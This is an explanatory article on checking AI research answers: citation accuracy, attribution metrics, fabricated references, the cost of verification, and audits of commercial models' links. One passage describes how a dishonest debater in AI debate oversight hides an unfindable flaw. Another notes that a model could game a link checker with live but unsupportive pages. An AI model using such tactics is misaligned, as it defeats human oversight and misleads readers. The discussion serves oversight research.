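# Checking an AI Research Partner: Citations, Sources and Verifiable Steps

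## What a user can check in an AI answer

People now use AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer research questions. These systems run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned from a vast body of writing. Their answers often include citations (links to web pages or references to papers), and some products also show written reasoning. A reader who doubts an answer can open the sources or follow the steps. The usefulness of these checks varies considerably, because an answer can be wrong even when every citation in it is accurate.

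Here is a constructed example. Someone asks an AI system whether a follow-up programme for patients leaving hospital works, and the reply reads:

> A randomised trial found that the programme cut hospital readmissions (source A). The region adopted the programme in 2019 (source B). Readmissions in the region fell in 2020 (source C). The programme therefore worked there.

Even if all three sources exist and each supports its sentence, the last sentence does not follow, because in 2020 the pandemic kept people out of hospital whether or not their region had a programme. Real American figures give an idea of the size of the effect. *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay*, an analysis of a national readmissions database, reports that between 310,000 and 360,000 patients a month were back in hospital within 30 days from January 2018 to February 2020 (excluding each December,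 when the data cut off early). In April 2020 the number fell below 250,000, and the total for the year was about 10 percent lower than in 2019.

Part of the fall in readmissions comes from hospitals discharging fewer patients, which leaves fewer who can return. If a region discharges 10,000 patients one year and 8,500 the next, and 18 percent return each time, readmissions fall from 1,800 to 1,530 even if the programme did nothing. Rates moved much less than counts in *Investigating the Association Between Telemedicine Use and Timely Follow-Up Care*, which covers patients after hospital visits for heart conditions. The share who returned went from 18.3 percent in 2019 to 16.9 percent in the steadier phase of the pandemic in 2020, a difference that chance could explain. Even a clear drop in the rate may not mean the programme worked, because patients who die cannot be readmitted. Among the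 older Americans in *Hospitalizations and Mortality From Non–SARS-CoV-2 Causes Among Medicare Beneficiaries at US Hospitals*, the share who died within 30 days of admission for causes other than COVID-19 rose from around 9 or 10 percent in 2019 to 13.5 percent in April 2020. The US government evidently saw the problem, since it left the first half of 2020 out of its own assessment of hospitals' readmissions, according to KFF Health News.

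### The checks, in order

A reader of the answer about the programme might first check whether source A exists by searching for its title in a library index or a search engine. The title matters most because authors' names and journal names can match by coincidence. For that reason, Niimi (2025) went by title when checking model-generated references in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*. Publishers' records hold the correct value for every detail of a reference, so references are among the few parts of an AI answer that a reader can verify almost mechanically. However, the same paper may have appeared as a preprint, in conference proceedings and in a journal, with a different year each time, and a reference to any of these versions is legitimate. Once the reader has found the paper, they still need to check what it says.

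A user can next check whether each link opens. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic grader for cited reports that gives a link one point if the page opens and none if the attempt ends in an error, a timeout or a block. A failed link does not show that the system invented the source, because the page may be behind a paywall or have been taken down. A link that opens may still lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim.

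The same grader then has a model judge (a language model that grades outputs) check whether the page is on the same topic as the claim and whether it supports the claim's particular facts, numbers and dates. A page that contradicts the facts or never mentions them fails on support, though it may pass on topic. If source A reported that the trial found no benefit, for example, it would still be about the right programme. Someone who clicks a link, recognises the subject and closes the tab has checked only the topic. The leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested nearly always passed on access, usually passed on topic, and did far worse on support.

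A source that supports the claim can itself be wrong. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a false answer may correctly cite a document containing false information. Systems also differ in how well they choose sources. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that human testers caught its early research agents choosing content farms, sites that produce pages to rank high in search results, over academic papers that ranked lower. Anthropic says that instructions about source quality helped. Whether a source is representative is harder to check than whether it is reliable. If researchers had run five trials of the readmissions programme and four had found no effect, Source A could be an excellent trial, accurately cited, and nothing in the answer would lead the reader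 to the other four.

To check the word "therefore", which has no source to look up, the reader has to ask what else might have made readmissions fall, and what comparison would separate the programme's effect from those other causes. A useful comparison here would be the readmission rate over the same months in similar regions that never adopted the programme. If the inference holds up to these questions, the conclusion is as good as the evidence behind it, though later evidence may still overturn it.

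The remaining check is whether the displayed reasons produced the answer, which concerns the system more than the subject. Those reasons include the citations and, in products that show one, the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes on its way to an answer (users often see only a summary). Wallat and colleagues use the example of a question about Germany's capital. A model that learned "Berlin" in training may answer from memory and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization. The citation would look exactly the same if the model had drawn its answer from the page, so readers cannot tell the difference by looking, and researchers have had to devise experiments to detect it. Wallat and colleagues therefore consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal influence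 on the statement.

Someone who only wants to know whether the readmissions programme worked may not need this last check. It matters more to someone who reads the displayed reasoning to decide how far to trust the system on the next question. An answer that passes could still be false, since the system might really have concluded from the 2020 figures that the programme succeeded, and displayed that reasoning accurately.

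### Attribution, citation recall and citation precision

Measuring how often sources support claims requires a definition of support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives one that later audits adopted. It calls a statement *s* "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides passages *P* with it and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

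Rashkin and colleagues use a running example of a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. The user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The judge first expands the reply into a sentence that can be understood on its own, "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The judge then compares that sentence with the source passage, which gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the release (November 1968) but not his age. The judge has to work out his age from the two dates, but they still count the statement as attributable because their definition allows some reasoning from the source, including arithmetic.

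They also fail a statement if its wording misleads, drops important context, or changes even a slight detail. For example, if source C gives the number of readmissions and the answer claims that the readmission *rate* fell, that claim is not attributable to source C. They deliberately don't assess the quality of the source, which they leave to separate measures.

How much reasoning the test should allow is a matter of judgement. Subtracting one date from another seems safe. Concluding "worked" from "adopted in 2019" and "fell in 2020" requires assuming that nothing else important changed, and that assumption is not in sources A, B or C.

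Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this definition into two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that their cited sources fully support. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs one, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow:

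$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number that each support part of a statement, when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Using both scores makes them harder to game. A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would collapse.

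The readmissions answer has four statements. Assume again that sources A, B and C are accurate, and vary only what happens at the end.

| Ending of the answer | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion has no citation | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |
| The conclusion cites sources A, B and C again | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% |
| The conclusion cites a press release announcing that the programme worked in the region | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
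| The answer stops before the conclusion | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |

The scores reflect the bad inference in the first two rows, where it appears as an unsupported statement. But citing the press release brings both scores to 100 percent, even if its writers made the same mistake about 2020 as the AI system. Stopping before the conclusion also brings both to 100 percent, though most readers would then draw that conclusion themselves.

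Scores also depend on how the grader divides the text. Liu and colleagues score whole sentences, although they acknowledge that one sentence may contain several claims, and they count only the citations inside each sentence. The software of Onweller and colleagues applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. An answer with one link at the end of each paragraph would therefore look much better cited under the second rule than under the first.

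### How systems produce cited answers

Two answers can look alike but get their citations in different ways. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on the subject, and its main distinction is between methods that rely on what a model learned in training and methods that bring in outside documents.

A model working from training alone writes a reference as it writes any other text, by producing a likely continuation. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. One of the references it gave, to "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", had four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The paper does not exist, but the journal does, some of the surnames belong to real marketing scholars, and the title resembles that of a real article. Niimi suggests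 that the model had merged several genuine records into one. In a further test of 100 computer-science references, he found that the model reproduced a paper's details almost word for word if the paper had more than about 1,000 citations, and was much less accurate on obscure ones. This is a small sample from one model, but the pattern makes sense because a famous paper's details recur throughout the training text. A user who spot-checks the best-known references will therefore overestimate the accuracy of the others.

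Models can still get citations wrong when they use web search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three newer models with web search a paper's title and first author and asked for the full reference. The models did much worse on recent papers than on famous ones, which Rao and Callison-Burch took as a sign that the models still relied on memory. Sometimes the author, title and venue were all wrong together, as if the model had substituted another entry, and an error like this sends a reader to the wrong work or to none. In other cases only a single detail was wrong, such as a page number, which is usually just a nuisance.

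In retrieval grounding, the system searches for documents, gives them to the model, and asks it to answer from them. Schreieder and colleagues found this to be the most common approach in the research they reviewed. Invented sources are much less of a concern when the citations point to documents the system has fetched. But the model can still misread a document, attribute one document's contents to another, or repeat a document's error. It can also answer from memory and cite whichever retrieved page looks closest. Wallat and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a statement about Germany's capital that cites a page about Berlin's nightlife. Users who upload their own documents choose the sources but run the same risks.

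Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, since a source found after the answer was written cannot have shaped it. The citations may still be accurate, and a reader can check them like any others. A less visible danger is that a search for pages that support a finished sentence will tend to find some, even if most of the evidence contradicts it. The system Anthropic described in 2025 searches before it writes but adds the citations afterwards. Several agents search and report their findings, a lead agent writes them up, and a separate agent then goes through the report and the documents to decide where the citations belong.

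Systems of that sort are deep research agents, which search in many rounds and write long cited reports. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare them to a game of telephone. In the systems they examined, one component condenses the search results, another writes notes from the condensed version, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into the report. Facts and citations can go astray at each handover, and Hirsch and colleagues sort the damage into four types, which the readmissions example can illustrate:

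- *Hallucination*: the notes record that readmissions fell, and the report adds "by a quarter", a figure found nowhere in the notes.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the report repeats a line from the notes that never had a citation.
- *Uncited output*: the notes credit source C for the fall, and the report drops the credit.
- *Insufficient citations*: a sentence in the report draws on sources B and C and cites only B.

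They add a fifth label for verbatim excerpts that lose their meaning when cut from the page. If source C attributed the fall to the pandemic in one sentence and gave the regional figure in the next, a search component might pass on only the figure. Neither the writing component nor a reader who looked only at the excerpt could then detect the omission, but a reader who opened the whole page would see it.

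### Sound and fluent reasoning

Sound reasoning here means reasoning that starts from true premises and reaches a conclusion that follows from them or that they support well. Logicians usually reserve the word for strict deductions, but little research would meet that standard. Fluent reasoning reads as competent, whether or not it is sound. In their audit, Liu and colleagues showed people a question and an answer and asked how far they agreed that the answer was "fluent and cohesive" and that it was helpful and informative. They scored the citations separately. In the four search products they examined in early 2023, answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying was responsible, because text lifted closely from a page matches its source well but often does not quite address the question. The finding may not hold for current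 products, but it shows that answers can make a better impression while having weaker support.

The readmissions answer is fluent, with a trial, a date, an outcome and a "therefore" in the order a competent analyst might put them. A sounder answer would use the same three sources but conclude that readmissions in the region fell in 2020, as they did across the country, and that without figures from comparable regions we can't tell whether the programme contributed. That conclusion is longer and less satisfying to someone who asked whether the programme works. The national fall is also missing from the original answer, so a reader who checked only what was on the page would have to recall it from memory.

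## What checking can establish in theory, and what it costs

A reader who ran every check on the readmissions answer would have to read three sources and then look for similar regions that never had the programme. They would then have done much of the work they wanted the AI system to do. A check is only useful if it takes less work than answering the question from scratch, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a theory of AI explanations around that condition.

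Fok and Weld wanted to explain disappointing results from experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations of the advice usually helped no more than simpler aids such as a confidence score. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice, whereas most explanations describe how the system arrived at it. Their table of 29 experimental tasks fits this theory. The explanation allowed verification in five tasks, and those were the only five in which it clearly helped the person and system together do better than either alone. But Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were in, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

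The theory works best on a maze, where the system draws a path to show that a way through exists. Finding a path may take a long search, but tracing one takes seconds, and anyone can see if it runs through a wall. The check only works in one direction, since a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. How the system found the path doesn't affect the check. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness.

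Their counterexample is a film review. The system classifies the review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the system, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can only discover that by reading the rest, so checking the answer means doing the whole task. The same kind of highlighting works well for the question of where Albert Einstein was born, if it picks out the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm.

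Sources A, B and C in the readmissions answer are like the Einstein case. The "therefore" is closer to another of Fok and Weld's examples, in which a system names the nearest of a maze's three exits but draws only the path to that one. The path may be valid, but the reader needs to see the other two paths to know which is shortest. "The programme worked" is also a comparison, and the answer gives only one side of it.

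*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, makes a similar distinction based on cost. Using AI to extract fields from documents can save money even if someone reviews every output, because reviewing costs much less than extracting. In judgement-heavy work, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so the tool doesn't save money.

### When a check is worth its cost

The decision to check comes down to four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Then check when

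$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that source C doesn't contain the regional figure, and that four minutes of reading the source would reveal such an error 80 percent of the time. If a wrong figure would take two hours to fix later, the check saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 120 = 9.6 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If the figure is a passing detail that would take 20 minutes to fix, the check saves only 1.6 minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing.

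The rule can also be used to choose between a quick check and a thorough one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives that, for AI agents that pass work to one another, the more thorough check is worth having if its extra cost is less than the extra chance of detection multiplied by the chance of an error and the loss it would cause. Further gains in detection tend to take more work. According to *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), early checking catches the obvious errors, and going deeper means recomputing results or consulting an expert.

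How long should someone keep looking? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on measuring the time that AI saves, assumes that the chance of still having missed an error falls exponentially as the checker reads on. In his example an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and costs ten hours if it slips through. The error rate at which checking begins to pay is then

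$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{5}{600 - 10} \approx 0.85\%$$

Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes for a model that is wrong in 10 percent of drafts and about 4 minutes for one that is wrong in 2 percent. The share of drafts that go out with an error is 0.85 percent in both cases, because the worker with the better model checks less. In this theoretical model, better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate until the error rate drops below the threshold. The exact result depends on the exponential assumption, and Lijo finds that the share changes under other assumptions about how detection works.

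A reader can also use a quick check to decide which answers need a slower, more expensive one. Under the best policy in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), the reader accepts answers that score high on the quick check, rejects those that score low, and sends the rest to the slower check. The cutoffs depend on the stakes. If the quick score is an accurate probability that an answer is right, accepting a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as an expert's review, and rejecting a right one costs five times as much as the review, then the expert should review every answer that scores between 20 and 95 percent.

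### What a sample of citations shows

Few readers will open every link in a long report, but a reader might open ten at random. If 10 percent of the citations are bad, the chance that all ten are good is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the reader has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one bad citation. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 29 checks.

A bad citation is a good reason to look harder, but finding none is less informative than it feels. If the reader doesn't know the error rate beforehand, ten clean checks rule out only error rates above about 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

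The sample also gives little assurance about the claim that a decision rests on. In a report with 40 citations, ten random checks have a one in four chance of including the citation behind that claim. If they miss it, and errors are independent at a known rate of 10 percent, that citation still has a 10 percent chance of being bad, even if all ten sampled citations were good. Opening it directly would have been a much better use of the time. The cost rule leads to the same choice, since *L* is large for that claim and small for most of the others.

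This changes if errors cluster. Suppose one report in ten has nothing but bad citations and the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 10 percent, but ten random checks per report now find a bad citation in only 10 percent of reports. However, checking one citation is enough to tell whether a report's citations are all bad or all good.

### Long chains of steps

A conclusion that needs every step of an argument is less certain than any one of the steps. If thirty steps are each right 98 percent of the time, independently of each other, the chance that all of them are right is

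$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

Each step would have to be right about 99.8 percent of the time for the whole chain to have a 95 percent chance of being correct. If a step is wrong, the conclusion can still be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it.

When each step has a 98 percent chance of being right but the steps are not independent, the chance that all thirty are right can be anywhere from 40 to 98 percent. It is highest when the steps are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they all use the same dataset, and lowest, at 1 − 30 × 0.02 = 40 percent, when no two errors ever occur together.

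Errors that occur together therefore help the chain, but they can weaken the checking. Two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of errors will together miss 4 percent if their mistakes are independent. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. This is a concern when one language model checks another, since both may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

Steps can also inherit errors. In the model of *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, each step either goes wrong by itself, with probability *g*, or takes over a bad input that its check failed to catch. If the check catches a share *ρ* of bad inputs, the share of bad outputs in a long chain settles at

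$$m = \frac{g}{g + \rho - g\rho}$$

With *g* at 2 percent and no checks, every output eventually goes bad. A check that catches a fifth of bad inputs lowers the share of bad outputs to about 9 percent, one that catches four fifths lowers it to 2.5 percent, and a perfect one lowers it to 2 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having some check at every handover, even a mediocre one. The model is simplified, but it suggests that readers of a long report should look at intermediate results as well as the final ones.

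### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

The arithmetic so far assumes that someone who examines a faulty step has a fair chance of seeing the fault. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe arguments for which this assumption fails. They were testing debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two debaters defend opposite answers and a human judge examines only a small part of the argument. Using human debaters, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

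Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A mathematical test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater denies that it has any, picks some number *X*, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number. Each claim may look plausible by itself. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, making the false claims a smaller and smaller part of a growing argument.

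Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why the two arguments differ. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as those about an iceberg or a ball on a string. For every question they studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The dishonest debater chooses a relevant sub-claim that would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process.

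A judge who samples steps will find that every one is right in the honest argument and almost every one is right in the dishonest argument. If one step in a thousand is false, ten random checks will include it 1 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument on this basis only if it is short enough for us to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. The problem can arise even when nobody is dishonest, and they note that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

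Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which they revised in July 2026 after correcting an error in the main theorem. Their protocol no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. A "prover" breaks the problem into sub-claims, and an "estimator" gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover breaks that sub-claim down in the same way, and the process repeats until a human can judge what remains. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

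Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover can only guess which one is false and will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The estimator therefore wins by expressing the right amount of uncertainty, and the prover gains very little from the obfuscation.

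The result rests on two main assumptions about honest arguments. The prover must be able to answer every sub-claim in its own breakdown. The breakdown must also be "stable", meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion may change with probability at most *ρε* for some modest number *ρ* (unrelated to the detection rate above). Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to flip, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of thirty steps that must all be right is much less stable, with *ρ* at 30, because errors compound as they did in the 40 percent calculation above.

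The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, could go to a computer proof checker instead. The guarantee against false arguments doesn't require stability, but it holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its procedure can't be run because it requires the true answers, and whether training would produce such an estimator is an open empirical question.

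The protocol is a method for training AI systems, so a reader can't apply it to a finished report, but they can still use the idea of stability. A few undetected errors matter little if a conclusion draws on twenty studies and would still hold without four of them. When a conclusion depends on thirty steps, and a small error in any of them could overturn it, the reader has reason to withhold belief even without finding a mistake.

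### Checking claims or trusting a track record

People accept most of what they believe without checking it, and Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that they are right to. His basic case is a layperson who has no evidence for a claim but has good reason to think that an expert does. The layperson may be unable to gather, judge, or even understand the evidence. Hardwig holds that the belief is still rational, and that a layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

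Experts are in the same position in most of their work. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events involving charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the groups that analysed it spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig adds that most footnotes citing references are appeals to authority, so checking citations still leaves the reader relying on trust. Opening source A shows that researchers reported a fall in readmissions, but the reader still has to take their word for it.

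Deference can also give better results than checking. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999 percent of the time. When that person is unsure, it is sensible to accept the system's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson step by step. A reader who accepts only what they can check therefore misses accurate answers from AI systems and well-founded conclusions from experts.

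The strongest argument for checking is that it works even on sources that deserve no trust. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI system classifies only 10 percent of images correctly, but its explanations let people tell every time whether it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone can take the system's answer when it is right and otherwise rely on their own, which raises their accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent. If they always deferred to the system, they would be right only 10 percent of the time. Deferring to a system because of its past performance also can't make the pair more accurate than the system alone, because the person never catches its errors. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches by the role of the speaker, since anyone can inspect a proof without knowing who wrote it, whereas the credibility of testimony depends partly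 on who gives it and why.

It is doubtful whether an AI system's word counts as testimony. In Hardwig's account, experts earn deference through sustained inquiry, and the chain of authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. He allows a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert is biased or acting in bad faith, and he expects other experts to detect such people. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that conversational machines challenge a theory designed around human speakers. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), language models inherit the products of testimony but lack the standing of someone who testifies and takes responsibility. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than the details of who said what or what counted against it, which a reader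 would need to trace a claim back to someone with evidence.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, objects to relying on the track record itself. A parachute might open 99 percent of the time and yet, because of a design flaw, come close to failing on every jump. Pritchard calls such a success unsafe because it could easily have been a failure. He argues that generative AI is an unsafe source in the same way, however accurate it usually is, and that trusting it therefore doesn't yield knowledge. A reader may reply that they need an acceptable error rate more than they need knowledge, and that seems right when the stakes are low. The objection is harder to dismiss when the question differs from those in the system's track record, because a change in conditions can turn near failures into actual ones.

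Pritchard's own discussion suggests a way to combine the two views. He describes a slapdash tax adviser whom a client can rely on without trusting him, because his boss regularly audits his work. Similarly, a reader could check a system's answers until its record justified checking less. Building that record takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, a reader would have to check 352 drafts on the same kind of task, and find no errors in any of them, to show with 95 percent confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85 percent. Until then the reader is guessing at *p*, and it is better to guess high. With the same time lost to checking and to each error, and an error rate well above the threshold, someone who thinks the model ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task on average, including time lost to missed errors, while someone who thinks it ten times less reliable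 loses about 7.

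## Audits of the citations AI systems produce

Few readers will check 352 drafts to find out how often a system is wrong, but researchers can do the checking with software, and since 2023 they have audited many thousands of AI citations. An audit begins with a set of questions and the answers AI systems give. The software pairs each claim in an answer with its links and downloads the linked pages. A judge, now usually a language model, then decides whether each page supports the claim.

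In an early audit from 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four AI search products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences in their answers. Raters gave the same answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how useful they seemed.

### Links to pages that never existed

An audit can judge whether a cited page supports a claim only if the page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used software to check whether cited pages existed. The software requested each address and counted the link as dead if the server returned an error or failed to respond, unless the response suggested that the site was blocking automated visitors. It then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An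 archived copy meant that the page had existed and later disappeared. If there was no copy, Rao and colleagues concluded that the page had probably never existed.

They applied the test to answers that ten models from 2024 and 2025 gave to 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent of the links were dead, and 3 to 13 percent pointed to pages that apparently never existed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the lowest rate of apparently invented links (3.0 percent), and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest (13.3 percent).

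The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 percent of their links, against 4.8 percent for the eight models that answered after an ordinary web search. The gap comes from Gemini's agent, which averaged 113 links per question and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 percent, less than the average for ordinary search. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 4.8 percent of its links with ordinary search and 13.3 percent as a deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suspect that multi-step agents blend patterns from the pages they retrieve into plausible new addresses, but they couldn't see inside the products to confirm it.

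These estimates depend on the archive, which doesn't cover the whole web. If a real page disappeared before the archive copied it, the test counts its address as invented, which raises the estimate. The archive may also hold a copy of an error page at an invented address, which lowers the estimate. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because they didn't count links with ambiguous responses as dead. However, when they opened 600 such links from a second set of questions in a real browser, 89 percent led to working or access-restricted pages. They extrapolate that dead links among the ambiguous ones make up only about 2 percent of all links in that set. It therefore seems safer to treat 3 to 13 percent as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

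The results for four OpenAI search models also call for caution. The models had about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues infer that the models invented every one. They may be right, but real pages often disappear, and each of the other six models had at least some dead links with archived copies. A technical problem could also explain the lack of archived copies, for example if these products added a tracking tag to each address and the archive had no record of the address in that form.

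The second set of questions covered 32 fields, and the share of dead links ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine. For this set, Rao and colleagues took the links from the search results that came with each answer, so the dead links may be due to out-of-date search indexes as much as to how the models cite.

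Rao and colleagues also released a small program, urlhealth, that automates the dead-link and archive tests, and they let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, mostly because sites blocked it. If 11 percent of those were dead, as in the browser test, they would add one or two percentage points to the share of dead links. A breakdown of every link the models proposed lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's as probably invented, which seems inconsistent with the 0.6 percent.

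A model also has to act on what the program reports. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers didn't work. Since urlhealth doesn't check the content of the pages, a model could pass its test by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

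Rao and Callison-Burch tested how accurately three models with web search, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, produced references to papers. The models got 83.6 percent of individual details right, but only 50.9 percent of entries were entirely correct. That second figure rose to 78.3 percent when the models revised their entries against publishers' records. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval*, checked 400 references from the free versions of eight chatbots. Only 26.5 percent were entirely accurate, and nearly 40 percent were flawed or fabricated, though Grok and DeepSeek fabricated none. Some fabricated references have since appeared in print. Giving a model more time to reason may make its references more verifiable, according to *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability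 and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026).

### Working links that fail on support

Support is a much bigger problem than dead links. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, published an audit in May 2026 that put 130 research questions to 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages matched the topic of the claim. The share that supported the claim ranged from 39 to 77 percent. These are seven of the 11:

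| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its predecessor by 7 points. The three open-source models produced a properly cited report for only 17 to 40 percent of the questions.

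Onweller and colleagues ran every model inside their own research agent, with instructions on how to format citations and how much to search, so the same models may do better or worse in ChatGPT or Claude. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited finished products by running 303 questions through their websites, with results as of 27 August 2025. It reports that between 40 and 80 percent of the deep research modes' citations were accurate. GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79.1 percent, You.com's 72.3 percent and Perplexity's 58.0 percent. The paper gives two figures for Gemini's, 50.3 percent in the table and 40.3 percent in the text. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4 percent.

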